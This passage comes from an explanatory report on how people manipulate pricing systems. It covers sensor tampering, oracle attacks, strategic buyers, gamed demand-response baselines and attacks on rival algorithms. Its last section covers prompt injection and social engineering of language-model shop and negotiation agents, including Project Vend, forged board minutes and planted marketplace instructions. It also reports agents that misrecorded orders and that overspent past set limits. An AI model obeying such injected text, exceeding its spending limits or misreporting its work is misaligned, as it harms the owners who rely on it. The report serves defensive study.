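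The temperature reading jumped by 4°C on the evening of 6 April and by 5°C on the evening of 15 April, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Each jump set the highest temperature of the day. On 15 April, the reading had reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and fallen to 16.9°C before rising to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. Humidity dropped sharply at about the same time.

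The contracts for 6 and 15 April attracted about $1.4 million in bets, and each drew more than twice the usual amount for Paris. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that one bettor staked $119 on 15 April and made a profit of $21,398. The stake was 20 times the bettor's typical wager. Reports of the winnings on 6 April are less consistent. *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?* (Mealha, 2026) puts one user's profit that day at almost €30,000, although its headline gives €25,000.

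Other traders and amateur meteorologists noticed the jumps and discussed them online. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area had recorded the spike. Ruben Hallali, who runs the weather company HD Rain, reported the readings to the national weather service, Météo-France. HD Rain was already watching the station closely because it certifies parametric insurance, which pays out automatically when a measurement passes a set level. An insurer that relied on this sensor alone could have paid false claims.

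Météo-France inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police. It told DL News that the complaint was based on physical findings about one instrument and on the sensor data. Online rumours that somebody used a hair dryer or a lighter remain unconfirmed.

On 19 April, Polymarket switched to a sensor at another airport, Paris-Le Bourget, but still relied on a single source. According to Mealha, Polymarket did not cancel the earlier contracts or refund the losing bets.

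The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May and gave it to the national cybercrime office, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a July notice from the French gambling regulator, ANJ. The notice names no suspect and reports no arrest. In it, ANJ says it has ordered French internet providers to block Polymarket, and criticises the site for not checking users' identities. Without those checks, it is harder to find out who placed a winning bet, especially since the bettor of 15 April has deleted the account.

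### A hard case: can real trades be false data?

A heated thermometer clearly gives a false reading. The prices that Mango Markets' system used are harder to call false, because they came from actual purchases.

Mango Markets was an automated cryptocurrency exchange that let customers borrow against the value of their accounts. On 11 October 2022, the trader Avraham Eisenberg opened two accounts there. He used one to sell the other more than 480 million contracts whose value followed the price of MNGO, the exchange's own token, then worth about 4 cents. He then bought large amounts of MNGO on three other exchanges. Mango's price feed used data from these exchanges, according to a civil complaint that the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission filed in January 2023.

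The price rose more than tenfold within an hour. A rise from 4 to 40 cents on 480 million contracts would produce a paper profit of about $173 million. The second account lost as much as the first gained, but Mango's system let Eisenberg borrow against the winning account. He withdrew about $110 million in other cryptocurrencies that belonged to other customers. The price of MNGO then collapsed, leaving the collateral worth far less than the loans. Eisenberg returned about $67 million after negotiations with Mango's token holders. He publicly called his actions a profitable and legal trading strategy.

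A New York jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud in April 2024. In May 2025 the judge, Arun Subramanian, overturned all three convictions. He set aside the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the charges in the wrong district. Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico, and the links to New York were too weak. The judge acquitted him of wire fraud because the evidence did not show a false statement to Mango. The platform had no rules against what he did.

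The ruling therefore did not decide whether the trades were market manipulation. It held that using an automated system in a way its owners never intended does not necessarily involve making a false statement. Companies may be unable to recover their money in court when their own rules permit the transaction.

By the definitions used here, Eisenberg's purchases of MNGO were gaming, because the feed correctly reported what buyers had paid. Mango mistakenly assumed that it could sell the collateral at that price. In a market with few buyers, a modest purchase can multiply the price, but nobody could then sell hundreds of millions of tokens at the new price.

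Such a price is arguably false data. A market price is useful because it shows what independent buyers think something is worth, and a purchase made only to move a feed contains no such information. However, this argument depends on the buyer's motive, which a data feed cannot record, and an honest investor in a hurry could produce exactly the same prices. The case is clearer when one person is secretly both buyer and seller of the tokens themselves. Such a trade records demand that does not exist, so it is input manipulation if a pricing system reads it.

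Checking that each trade really took place would have stopped fake trades but not Eisenberg's real ones. Mango could have limited the losses from either kind of trade by capping how much anyone could borrow against a token with so few buyers.

### Combining several sources

Suppose an electricity retailer sets its prices partly by temperature and reads five weather stations. The median is the middle reading when all five are in order. The table shows what happens when an attacker raises some of the readings to 21.9°C, starting with the station that showed 16.9°C.

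| False stations | Readings in order (°C) | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7, 16.8, 16.9, 17.1, 17.3 | 16.9 | 17.0 |
| One | 16.7, 16.8, 17.1, 17.3, 21.9 | 17.1 | 18.0 |
| Two | 16.8, 17.1, 17.3, 21.9, 21.9 | 17.3 | 19.0 |
| Three | 17.1, 17.3, 21.9, 21.9, 21.9 | 21.9 | 20.0 |

If one or two stations give false readings, the median stays within the range of the genuine readings, even if the false ones are 1,000°C. A single reading that high would raise the mean to more than 200°C. An attacker needs a majority of the stations to control the median.

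Suppose three of the five feeds are weather websites that republish the reading from one airport sensor. An attacker who heats that sensor changes three feeds at once, and the median becomes 21.9°C, as in the last row. The retailer pays for five feeds but has only three independent sources, and it counts the airport sensor three times. If it counts that sensor once, the readings are 17.1, 17.3 and 21.9°C, and the median is 17.3°C.

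Feeds that agree to the last decimal, or fail at the same minute, probably share a source. The retailer should also ask each supplier where its data come from, because blending data from several stations may hide the overlap.

Separate sources can also move together because they measure the same market. Mango's feed drew on three exchanges, but one buyer could afford to trade on all of them. Buying on only one exchange would still have raised prices somewhat on the others, because traders buy a token where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive. Three exchanges with little trading protect a system less than one exchange with a lot of trading.

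Sales data are harder to diversify, because a shop has only one sales history. It can still compare separate records of the same sale, such as the order, the payment and the dispatch of the goods. Unpaid false orders appear in the order records but not in the payment or dispatch records. An employee who can edit all three could make a false sale match across them.

### Averaging over time and checking plausibility

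Averages over time protect against short spikes. If the price of MNGO had been ten times its normal level for half an hour, its 24-hour average would have risen by about 19%, from 4 cents to 4.75. The paper profit on 480 million contracts would have been $3.6 million instead of $173 million. A sensor that reads 5°C too high for an hour raises the day's average temperature by about 0.2°C, but Polymarket's contracts used the day's highest temperature, which a single false reading can determine.

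An average price lags behind the true price. If the true price of a token halves, a 24-hour average has fallen by only a quarter after 12 hours, and a lender that relies on it will lend too much. A lender could reduce this risk by valuing collateral at the lower of the current price and the average. To borrow against inflated collateral, an attacker would then have to keep the price high for hours, which costs more and gives others time to notice. Someone could still force the lender to sell a customer's collateral by briefly pushing the price down.

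Plausibility checks reject readings that are impossible or very unlikely. A rule that flagged any rise of more than 3°C in 12 minutes would have caught the second jump in Paris, and a comparison with nearby stations or the humidity record would have supported the alarm. But a patient attacker can raise a reading slowly. If a bet had depended on whether the temperature on 15 April reached 19°C, adding 0.2°C to the afternoon peak of 18.8°C would have been enough to change the result, and no reasonable limit would have caught it. The changes of up to 10% in the experiments by Su and colleagues would also pass most checks on single values.

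A company can defend against those smaller changes by storing each reading once, when it arrives, and building every later window from the stored copy. If a supplier sends a different value for a past moment, the system should hold the new value for review instead of silently replacing the stored one. Somebody has to examine the held values because genuine corrections are common. This rule would prevent attacks that need contradictory values, leaving only weaker attacks that use consistent ones.

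Longer histories may also help. In a test on electricity transformer data, all the attacks became weaker as the model's input window grew from 48 to 120 time steps. Su and colleagues suggest that the extra context makes the forecasts more stable. They ran this test on only one model. A company would also have to check that a longer window did not make its own forecasts slower to follow real changes in demand.

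## Customers and competitors who game a pricing algorithm

Customers and competitors game a pricing algorithm when they change their real behaviour to move its prices in their favour. The company's records of this behaviour are accurate but misleading, because the behaviour was meant to influence the price. Checks for fabricated records therefore won't detect a customer who really does refuse to buy in order to lower the price.

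### A buyer who refuses a good offer

Suppose a buyer wants one unit of an item in each of ten rounds and values each unit at 30. The seller doesn't know this value and posts a price of 20 in the first round. If the buyer accepts, the seller charges 28 in the other nine rounds. If the buyer refuses, the seller charges 10.

| First decision | Buyer's gain | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Buy at 20 | 10 + 9 × 2 = 28 | 20 + 9 × 28 = 272 |
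| Refuse | 0 + 9 × 20 = 180 | 0 + 9 × 10 = 90 |

By refusing, the buyer loses 10 in the first round but gains an extra 162 later. The seller correctly records that the buyer refused 20 and accepted 10, but wrongly concludes that the item is worth less than 20 to this buyer.

Researchers measure such losses as regret, the revenue a seller loses compared with charging the best fixed price throughout. Ordinary regret takes the buyer's decisions as given. The seller made sales only at 10, so the best fixed price appears to be 10, which would have earned 100. The seller earned 90, so its regret is only 10 and its algorithm appears to perform very well.

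Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, proposed a better measure called strategic regret. It compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from a truthful buyer, who buys whenever the price is no higher than the item's value:

strategic regret = rounds × best fixed price × chance that a truthful buyer accepts it − actual revenue

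A truthful buyer would have paid 30 in each of the ten rounds, for a total of 300. The seller's strategic regret is therefore 28 if the buyer accepts the first offer and 210 if the buyer refuses it.

### Why patience helps the buyer

The seller could make lying less profitable by testing for longer. Suppose it posts 20 in several test rounds and drops to 10 only if the buyer refuses in all of them. With six test rounds out of ten, the buyer still gains more by refusing (80) than by buying (68). With seven, the buyer gains 76 by buying and only 60 by refusing.

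This remedy takes too long if the buyer is patient. Over 1,000 rounds, the seller would need 643 test rounds to make a fully patient buyer accept. If each round matters 10% less to the buyer than the one before, 10 test rounds are enough, because the buyer hardly cares about the low prices that refusing would bring later.

Amin and colleagues proved that no pricing algorithm can avoid this problem. They define a buyer's horizon as the sum of the weights the buyer gives to all the rounds. It is 1,000 for a fully patient buyer over 1,000 rounds, and at most 10 for the impatient buyer above. In the worst case, any seller's strategic regret grows at least in proportion to this horizon. Against a fully patient buyer, the average loss per round therefore never disappears, however much data the seller collects.

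They also designed two algorithms for impatient buyers. One starts at the highest price and lowers it slightly after each refusal. With 10,000 rounds, each refusal would lower the price by about 1%, so a single lie gains little. The other runs in phases, each with test rounds followed by rounds at the price that earned the most in the tests. Buyers have no reason to lie in the later rounds of each phase, because those decisions don't affect future prices. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) showed that algorithms that only lower the price cannot get regret below roughly the square root of the number of rounds. It also presented an algorithm that comes much closer to the theoretical minimum.

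The proofs assume that the buyer knows the seller's algorithm and responds to it as well as possible. Few customers know that much, but a regular buyer can learn a lot by refusing once and watching the next price. The assumption that buyers are impatient is reasonable in online advertising, where an advertiser wants to reach people who have just looked at its product, but less so for a wholesaler that expects to place the same order every week for years.

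### Learning only from wins and losses

Online advertising exchanges auction the ad space on a web page each time somebody opens the page. The highest bidder wins if the bid exceeds a reserve price, and pays the reserve or the second-highest bid, whichever is greater. When only one advertiser bids, the price is the reserve.

Suppose a space is worth 30 to an advertiser, the reserve is 20 and nobody else bids. The advertiser pays 20 whether it bids 30 or 22. If the exchange estimates values from bids, the lower bid could reduce the next reserve without costing the advertiser anything.

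*Dynamic Incentive-aware Learning* (Golrezaei, Javanmard and Mirrokni, 2020) proposes a pricing method that removes this opportunity by learning only from who won. Bids of 22 and 30 then give it the same data. To bring down future reserves, the advertiser has to bid below 20 and lose a space that would have earned it a profit of 10. The exchange also updates its estimates only at the start of each episode, and the episodes grow longer. An advertiser who loses on purpose must therefore wait for lower reserves, so this method also relies on buyers being less patient than the seller.

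If the exchange knows the distribution of random variation in advertisers' valuations, its regret grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of the number of auctions. If it has to learn a fixed distribution, regret grows roughly with the square root of that number, and if the distribution keeps changing, roughly with the two-thirds power. Over a million auctions, these last two rates give 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

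Golrezaei expected the approach to help in many other marketplaces, according to MIT Sloan (2020). It offers less to an ordinary shop, which already sees only whether a customer buys. The seller in the ten-round example had no bids to ignore and still lost 210. Such a shop could delay its updates, but it would react more slowly to real changes in demand.

Golrezaei and colleagues also describe an earlier method that sets each buyer's reserve price from the other buyers' bids. Buyers cannot lower their own reserve by bidding less, so the method works even with patient buyers. However, it needs several buyers with similar tastes, and presumably fails if they coordinate their bids.

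*Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing* (Huh and Kandasamy, 2025) studies several recurring buyers who misreport how much they value a product to influence later prices. Its method can keep the seller's long-run loss to a small share of the possible revenue, but computing time rises steeply as that share shrinks.

Prices can also depend on details that customers report, such as the distance they drive each year. A driver might game the insurer by driving less to get a cheaper quote, or supply a false input by only claiming to drive less. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that collecting more data does not remove the resulting error, because customers keep adjusting their answers to the pricing rule. *SALE* (2026) proposes announcing periods in which reported details do not affect the price. Customers then have no reason to alter them, and the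 seller can use what it learns to correct its prices in other periods.

### Tolerating a limited number of misleading answers

Other researchers ignore buyers' motives and assume that at most C of the seller's T observations are misleading, whether because of mistakes, forgery or gaming. They look for algorithms whose losses grow slowly as C increases.

*Toward Optimal Regret in Robust Pricing* (Kalupahana, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) studies a seller whose customers all place the same unknown value on a product. Suppose that value is 30 and the seller knows only that it lies between 0 and 64. The seller can find it by repeatedly halving the range, so it posts 32, makes no sale, and then posts 16. If the customer refuses 16 to mislead the seller, the search continues between 0 and 16. The seller ends up charging just under 16 and loses more than 14 in every later round compared with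 charging 30.

The researchers' algorithm tests both ends of each range before halving it again. The lower end should produce a sale and the upper end should not. In this case the seller posts the upper end, 16, again. If a customer buys, the algorithm rejects the range and returns to the one from 0 to 32. A round of tests without a misleading answer brings the search one step closer to the true value, and a round with one moves it at most one step further away, so the damage grows in proportion to C.

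Once the range is very narrow, the algorithm keeps checking both ends of the range before it settles on a price. If the seller knows C, the algorithm can stop checking after C + 1 consistent results, since they cannot all be misleading. If the seller doesn't know C, the algorithm tests the upper end less and less often.

Over T rounds with C misleading answers, regret grows with C + log T if the seller knows C, and with C + log² T if it does not. The best earlier result was C × log log T. For a million rounds with 1,000 misleading answers, the two new formulas give about 1,020 and 1,400, and the earlier one gives about 4,300, ignoring constants. Any algorithm that does not randomise its prices will suffer some loss in proportion to C, because C misleading answers can make a market where customers would pay 40 look like one where they would pay only 20.

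*Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (2026) studies the same problem for prices that depend on features of the product or customer. Its adversary can choose which rounds to corrupt as pricing proceeds, and can see the price before giving a false answer.

These algorithms suit a seller with many customers, a few of whom occasionally try to manipulate the price. They offer little protection against one customer who accounts for most sales. That customer can refuse every test, so C approaches T and the guarantee becomes meaningless.

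### Drivers, paper mills and airline seats

An Uber fare consists of a base cost and a surge fee that depends on supply and demand, as *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* explains. Drivers at Reagan National Airport near Washington, D.C., found they could raise the surge fee by making themselves unavailable. WJLA's *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges*, a local television report, describes a car park where 120 to 150 drivers waited for passengers. They switched off their apps together for a minute or two, several times a night.

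One driver said that drivers switched off their apps together five minutes before a plane landed, and that the surge reached $10, $12 or sometimes $19 (Youn, 2019, *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport*). They then switched the apps back on and collected the higher fares. Lyft treated the report as an allegation of fraud and said drivers could lose their accounts. Uber said the practice was neither widespread nor allowed. A drivers' group replied that its members were working within the companies' terms to cover their basic needs. The evidence comes mainly from unnamed drivers, and neither report estimates how much passengers overpaid in total.

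A better-documented case involves two paper mills in Maine that gamed an electricity programme. The grid operator, ISO New England, paid large customers to use less power at busy times. To measure the saving, it estimated how much each customer would otherwise have used. This estimate, called the baseline, started as the customer's average use over five working days. If a mill had a baseline of 19 megawatts (MW) and drew 16 MW from the grid, the operator paid it for saving 3 MW.

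In *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013), the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US electricity markets, describes a scheme by Lincoln Paper and Tissue, a company that normally generated some of its own electricity. On the five baseline days in July 2007, Lincoln turned its generator down by about 3 MW during the measured hours and bought the missing power from the grid for about $10,000. It then ran the generator as usual, which made it appear to have cut its demand on the grid by 3 MW each day. The grid operator paid Lincoln $5,015 for the first day alone.

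The operator updated the baseline with each day's consumption, which should have corrected it, but left out every day on which it had accepted a customer's offer to save power. Lincoln made an offer almost every working day at the lowest permitted price, $50 per megawatt-hour, and the operator almost always accepted. In February 2008 the minimum price rose to $121 and the operator stopped accepting Lincoln's offers.

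Rumford Paper used the same method on a larger scale, on the advice of the consultant Richard Silkman. FERC set out the facts and the settlement in *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013).

| | Lincoln | Rumford |
|---|---|---|
| Generation cut during baseline days | 3 MW | 30–40 MW |
| Cost of replacement power | $10,000 | $120,000 |
| Paid by consumers for false savings | $445,901 | $3.34 million |
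| Received by the mill | $379,016 | $2.84 million |
| Penalty | $5 million | $10 million |

Lincoln received about $38 for every dollar it spent on raising its baseline, and Rumford received about $24. Both went bankrupt, so neither paid the full penalty. Rumford agreed to pay $3.04 million in all, including the money it returned. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016) left the bankruptcy court to decide how much Lincoln would pay. Both mills accepted the facts in their settlements but neither admitted nor denied fraud.

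In a separate order, FERC found that Silkman's firm, Competitive Energy Services, had also manipulated the market. It fined the firm $7.5 million and Silkman $1.25 million (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand Response Program*, 2013). Silkman and the firm settled seven years later for $1.475 million, payable over seven years (Portland Press Herald, *Long-running dispute over regional energy market settled*, 2020).

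Disputes over energy savings now involve far larger sums. In April 2026 FERC imposed a $722 million penalty on American Efficient and related companies, and ordered them to return about $410 million, after finding that they had collected payments for an energy efficiency project that did not reduce energy use. That case concerned a different kind of programme, and FERC's summary does not mention an inflated baseline.

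Lincoln had to spend $10,000 to mislead the grid operator, but misleading an airline can be free. The attackers who kept renewing holds on the flight that Amadeus monitored never paid for the seats. Suppose a traveller holds six seats for 20 days, hoping to save 50 on each, or 300 in total. A non-refundable fee of 5 per seat per day would cost the traveller 600 and make the plan unprofitable. Honest customers would pay 5 to hold one seat overnight, although some would probably book elsewhere instead.

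### Steering a rival's pricing algorithm

A competitor can influence a pricing algorithm by changing its own prices. *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets* (Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye, 2023) simulated two sellers of the same product, an attacker and a target. The target used Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error which price is most profitable in the long run. The researchers trained the target against a copy of itself and then stopped its learning. The attacker started with no knowledge of the target's strategy.

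The attacker first varies its price and records the target's responses to build a map of the target's next price for every pair of current prices. It then searches the map for the repeating sequence of prices that earns it the most. Completing the map required at most 1,753 price changes. That would take about six days if the target responded every five minutes, but nearly five years if it responded once a day.

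The target's owner can defend against an attack by retraining the algorithm. When the researchers let both sides keep retraining and attacking, profits gradually fell. An attacker might therefore prefer what the researchers call adversarial collusion, steering the target towards prices that raise both sellers' profits. The target's owner then has little reason to interfere and may not know about the manipulation.

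The table shows profits per round, with prices scaled from 0 to 1 and no production costs. Each row uses a different learning algorithm and a different model of how customers choose.

| Customers' choice | Selfish attack: target / attacker | Adversarial collusion: each seller |
|---|---|---|
| All buy from the cheaper seller | 0 / 0.600 | 0.300 |
| The cheaper seller gets all sales, but fewer people buy at high prices | 0 / 0.243 | 0.091 |
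| Most prefer the cheaper seller, but not all | 0.229 / 0.363 | 0.255 |

The attacker gives up between 30% and 63% of its profit to make the arrangement more stable. In another variant, the attacker takes most of the gain and keeps the target's profit close to its level before the attack. Rocher and colleagues think this variant would be less stable, since the target could see that the attacker was earning much more.

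To illustrate the harm, the researchers converted these results to euros. In one example, 100 people need a medicine that costs €1 to make, and they always buy from the cheaper seller. Without an attack, competition drives the price down to €1. In the selfish attack, the target charges €21, while the attacker charges €16, makes every sale and earns a profit of €1,500. Under adversarial collusion, both charge €16 and earn €750 each. The patients pay €1,500 too much in total whether the target loses or gains. The example probably exaggerates the harm, since sellers in most real markets charge more than their costs even without an attack.

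The attack also worked in simulations with three sellers, but the map grows about 25 times larger with each additional seller. The simulations held demand and stock constant, while in real markets both change as the attacker explores. Simple pricing rules would be easier to steer. In 2011, for example, a seller on Amazon priced a book about flies at 1.270589 times a competitor's price. A competitor who wanted that seller to charge $50 would have needed only to charge $39.35.

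A company can also exploit a competitor's algorithm while that algorithm is still learning. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) analyses two firms whose algorithms gradually shift from a high price to a low one. Both always reach the low price, but each firm chooses how fast its own algorithm learns, and the profits made along the way count towards its total.

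In their numerical example, each firm earns 8 when both charge the high price and loses 1 when both charge the low price. If only one cuts its price, it earns 9 and the other loses 3. Cutting the price therefore gains a firm 1 if its competitor charges the high price, but 2 if the competitor has already cut. A firm that cuts quickly makes its competitor's algorithm cut faster, which ends the profitable period early. If the competitor's learning rate is 1, a firm earns the most with a learning rate of about 0.91.

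Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that under some conditions both firms will choose to limit how fast their algorithms learn. When undercutting a high-priced competitor brings the larger gain, however, each firm always prefers to learn faster. A regulator therefore can't assume that customers are safe, even if the algorithms use simple rules and eventually reach competitive prices. The model has only two firms and two prices, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a real market.

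Either tactic might be legal. Rocher and colleagues note that European courts have given firms considerable freedom to set prices on their own, and that US officials have suggested that algorithmic collusion is legal without an agreement. In Europe, adversarial collusion might become unlawful if the owner of the targeted algorithm learned of the manipulation and let it continue. The researchers suggest that regulators could presume it unlawful to program an algorithm to maximise competitors' joint profits, unless the company shows otherwise.

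### A hard case: waiting, agreeing to wait and misleading discounts

The shop from the earlier examples charges 30 and sells 40 units a day. If one customer waits for a discount, the shop sells 39, lowers the 100 in its demand formula to 99 and charges 29.75 the next day. If ten customers agree to wait, the shop sells 30 and charges 27.50 the next day.

A rival could achieve more with a temporary discount. Suppose it cuts its price for a week and the shop's demand falls to 80 − 2p. The shop lowers its price to 25, expects to sell 30 units a day and orders stock accordingly. When the rival ends the discount, demand at the shop returns to 50 units a day at that price, so 20 customers find nothing left and may go to the rival.

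Most people would call the lone customer's behaviour ordinary shopping, but it is harder to say where manipulation begins. Deception is one possible test. In its daily offers, Lincoln told the grid operator that the mill was willing to use less power, when it had no intention of doing so. The waiting customers and the discounting rival say nothing false, so they would all be cleared under a test based on false statements, as Eisenberg was of wire fraud in the Mango Markets case.

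However, conduct can mislead as effectively as words. Lincoln argued that no rule prohibited turning down its generator on the baseline days. FERC replied that fraud does not require breaking a specific rule, and that running the generator less in exactly those hours had no legitimate purpose. This reasoning works for Lincoln, but applied elsewhere it could make ordinary haggling count as fraud. The buyer who refused to pay 20 for an item worth 30 also gave up money only to influence later prices, and haggling consists largely of such refusals.

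Another possible test is whether people coordinate. Under this test, the ten customers would be treated differently from the one, and the airport drivers would be in the wrong. The reason for it is that a group can move a price much further than one person can. But a single large buyer can have the same effect as ten small ones, and the attacker in the simulations by Rocher and colleagues acts alone. Strikes and consumer boycotts also depend on coordination, and many people consider them legitimate.

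If manipulation were judged by harm to others, the ten customers would be easier to excuse than the drivers or the mills. The customers' waiting lowers the price for everyone else, and only the shop loses money. The drivers made passengers pay more, and the mills made other electricity consumers pay. But ordinary trade also harms third parties. For example, a family that books a flight early may raise the fare for later passengers, and people don't consider that manipulation.

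Deception is the most useful of these tests, provided that it covers conduct as well as words and that the other party was entitled to rely on what the conduct implied. ISO New England was paying for a reduction in consumption, so it was entitled to expect the baseline to reflect normal use. A shop isn't entitled to expect customers to buy as soon as they can afford to. FERC defines fraud more broadly, to include any action taken for the purpose of "impairing, obstructing or defeating a well-functioning market".

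Under either definition, the rival's discount is the hardest to judge, because customers did pay less that week. If the rival's staff had written in an internal message that they aimed to leave the shop short of stock, that would be strong evidence of manipulation. Without such a message, the shop would know only that a competitor had held a sale.

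## Persuading a language model that sets or negotiates prices

Some pricing systems use a language model to quote prices or negotiate in writing. A customer can then try to change a price by writing to the model, without placing an order or altering any record.

A conventional pricing system keeps its program separate from its data. If a customer types "charge me 1" into the address field, the program stores those words as an address. A language model reads its owner's instructions, the price list and the customer's message as one continuous text, and any part of that text can influence the answer. Developers mark where the customer's message begins and train the model to give the owner's instructions priority. But the model has learned this distinction only from examples and sometimes gets it wrong.

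### Haggling, lying and prompt injection

Suppose the shop from the earlier examples lets a language model answer customers and quote prices. The list price is 30 and the unit cost is 10. A customer who offers to buy 20 units at 25 each is haggling honestly, and the shop may well gain by accepting. A customer who pretends to be a nurse to get a discount for health workers is lying about a fact. A customer who writes that head office has just cut the price of this order to 1 is attempting prompt injection.

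Prompt injection means placing text in a language model's input so that the model follows it as if it were an instruction from the owner. The attacker can type the text into a chat or plant it in a web page, product listing or document that the model will read later. Prompt injection and the nurse's lie are both forms of input manipulation, but they need different defences. The shop can check the nurse's claim by asking for a staff card. It doesn't need to verify a message supposedly from head office, because head office has other ways to change a price.

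### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a 2025 trial in which one of its models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. Its instructions were to make a profit. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, supplied the physical labour.

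Employees talked Claudius into issuing many discount codes, and it let other customers use them to reduce prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. When one employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it started offering them again within days. It also bought a large batch of metal cubes and priced them below cost, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. The shop lost money overall, though Anthropic's account gives no total. Anthropic suspected that the model's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests.

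Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a December follow-up, covers a second phase with the newer models Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5, in which weeks with a loss became rare. Claudius could now see what each item had cost and collect payment before ordering. Its new instructions also made it research prices and delivery times before giving a quote, which Anthropic counts among the most effective changes.

Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as a chief executive whose approval was needed for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite Seymour.

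The improvement is hard to attribute to any one cause, since the models, tools and instructions all changed and employees had grown tired of asking for discounts. Claudius still accepted claims without evidence. During a vote on the chief executive's name, it relied on an employee's claim that a whole department had voted one way. It then announced that a member of staff had been elected to run the business, and the project's overseers had to intervene.

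### The newspaper trial and later shops

In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* let its newsroom test both versions. The agent started with $1,000 and could place orders of up to $80, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. Joanna Stern, who stocked the machine, describes the three-week trial in an article republished by To Vima.

The first version, which ran on Sonnet 3.7, refused improper requests while only a few people were using it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One persuaded Claudius, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it then declared a day of free goods. Another cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. Claudius also approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt. A PlayStation costs far more than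 the $80 limit, so either a person approved that order or nothing enforced the limit.

The second version used Sonnet 4.5 and had Seymour as its chief executive. It resisted persuasion until a journalist produced forged board minutes that suspended Seymour's powers and all profit-making sales. Seymour accepted the minutes after discussing them with Claudius, and everything became free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested the long history of messages may have made it harder for the model to keep track of its goals. Anthropic also said the model had fewer safeguards than the one it offers to the public.

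Andon Labs' newer agents appear harder to persuade. At Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an agent called Luna, a customer tried to bargain over a $75 hoodie and find out the shop's margins, but failed at both (Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026)). *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a test in which about 25 Fortune journalists tried to mislead a purchasing agent called Vendo. Vendo rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper, but it lost track of several orders when dozens of requests arrived at once, and recorded items as bought when they were not. These anecdotes are encouraging, but neither test lasted as long or pressed as hard on prices as the newsroom trial.

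### Experiments with buying and negotiating agents

Controlled studies give a better idea of which kinds of manipulation work. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) simulated a market in which agents for customers chose between agents for restaurants or building contractors. Some businesses' descriptions included fake awards, invented customer reviews or warnings of food poisoning at competitors. Others contained instructions to choose that business every time, or fake emergency alerts telling agents not to contact its rivals.

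Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these manipulations. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, although the fake alerts had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often sent every payment to the manipulator when they were given planted instructions. All the models also favoured the first offer to arrive, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. A business could exploit that without deception by replying faster.

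Sonnet 4.5 is also the model that accepted the forged board minutes. The attacks in the simulated businesses were fixed texts, while the journalists could keep trying new arguments for days. A persistent customer may therefore still persuade a model that has passed a test using prepared attacks.

Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, automated that persistence. Their program wrote many variants of an opponent's instructions, played each against the target model and kept those that earned the most. It then varied those and repeated the process. Nobody told the opponent to deceive, but the search produced false commitments and extreme opening demands because these tactics earned more.

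In one game, two players divided 100, and each had a private cost of 30, so an even split gave each a profit of 20. The last column follows from the rules, since the two profits can total at most 40.

| Target model | Opponent's profit before search | After search | Most the target could have made |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 |
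| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | 0.9 |

Five of the six models therefore lost money on average, although they could have walked away with nothing lost.

Training a model on the results of its own negotiations can make it a tougher negotiator. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a trained model with 30 billion parameters bargained against sellers who begged, insulted or refused to concede. Against the begging seller, it scored 0.70 on a measure of how far it got the price down, compared with 0.42 for the general-purpose GPT-5.4. But Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, found that training a smaller model for profit also made it less honest, which could expose a company to customer complaints.

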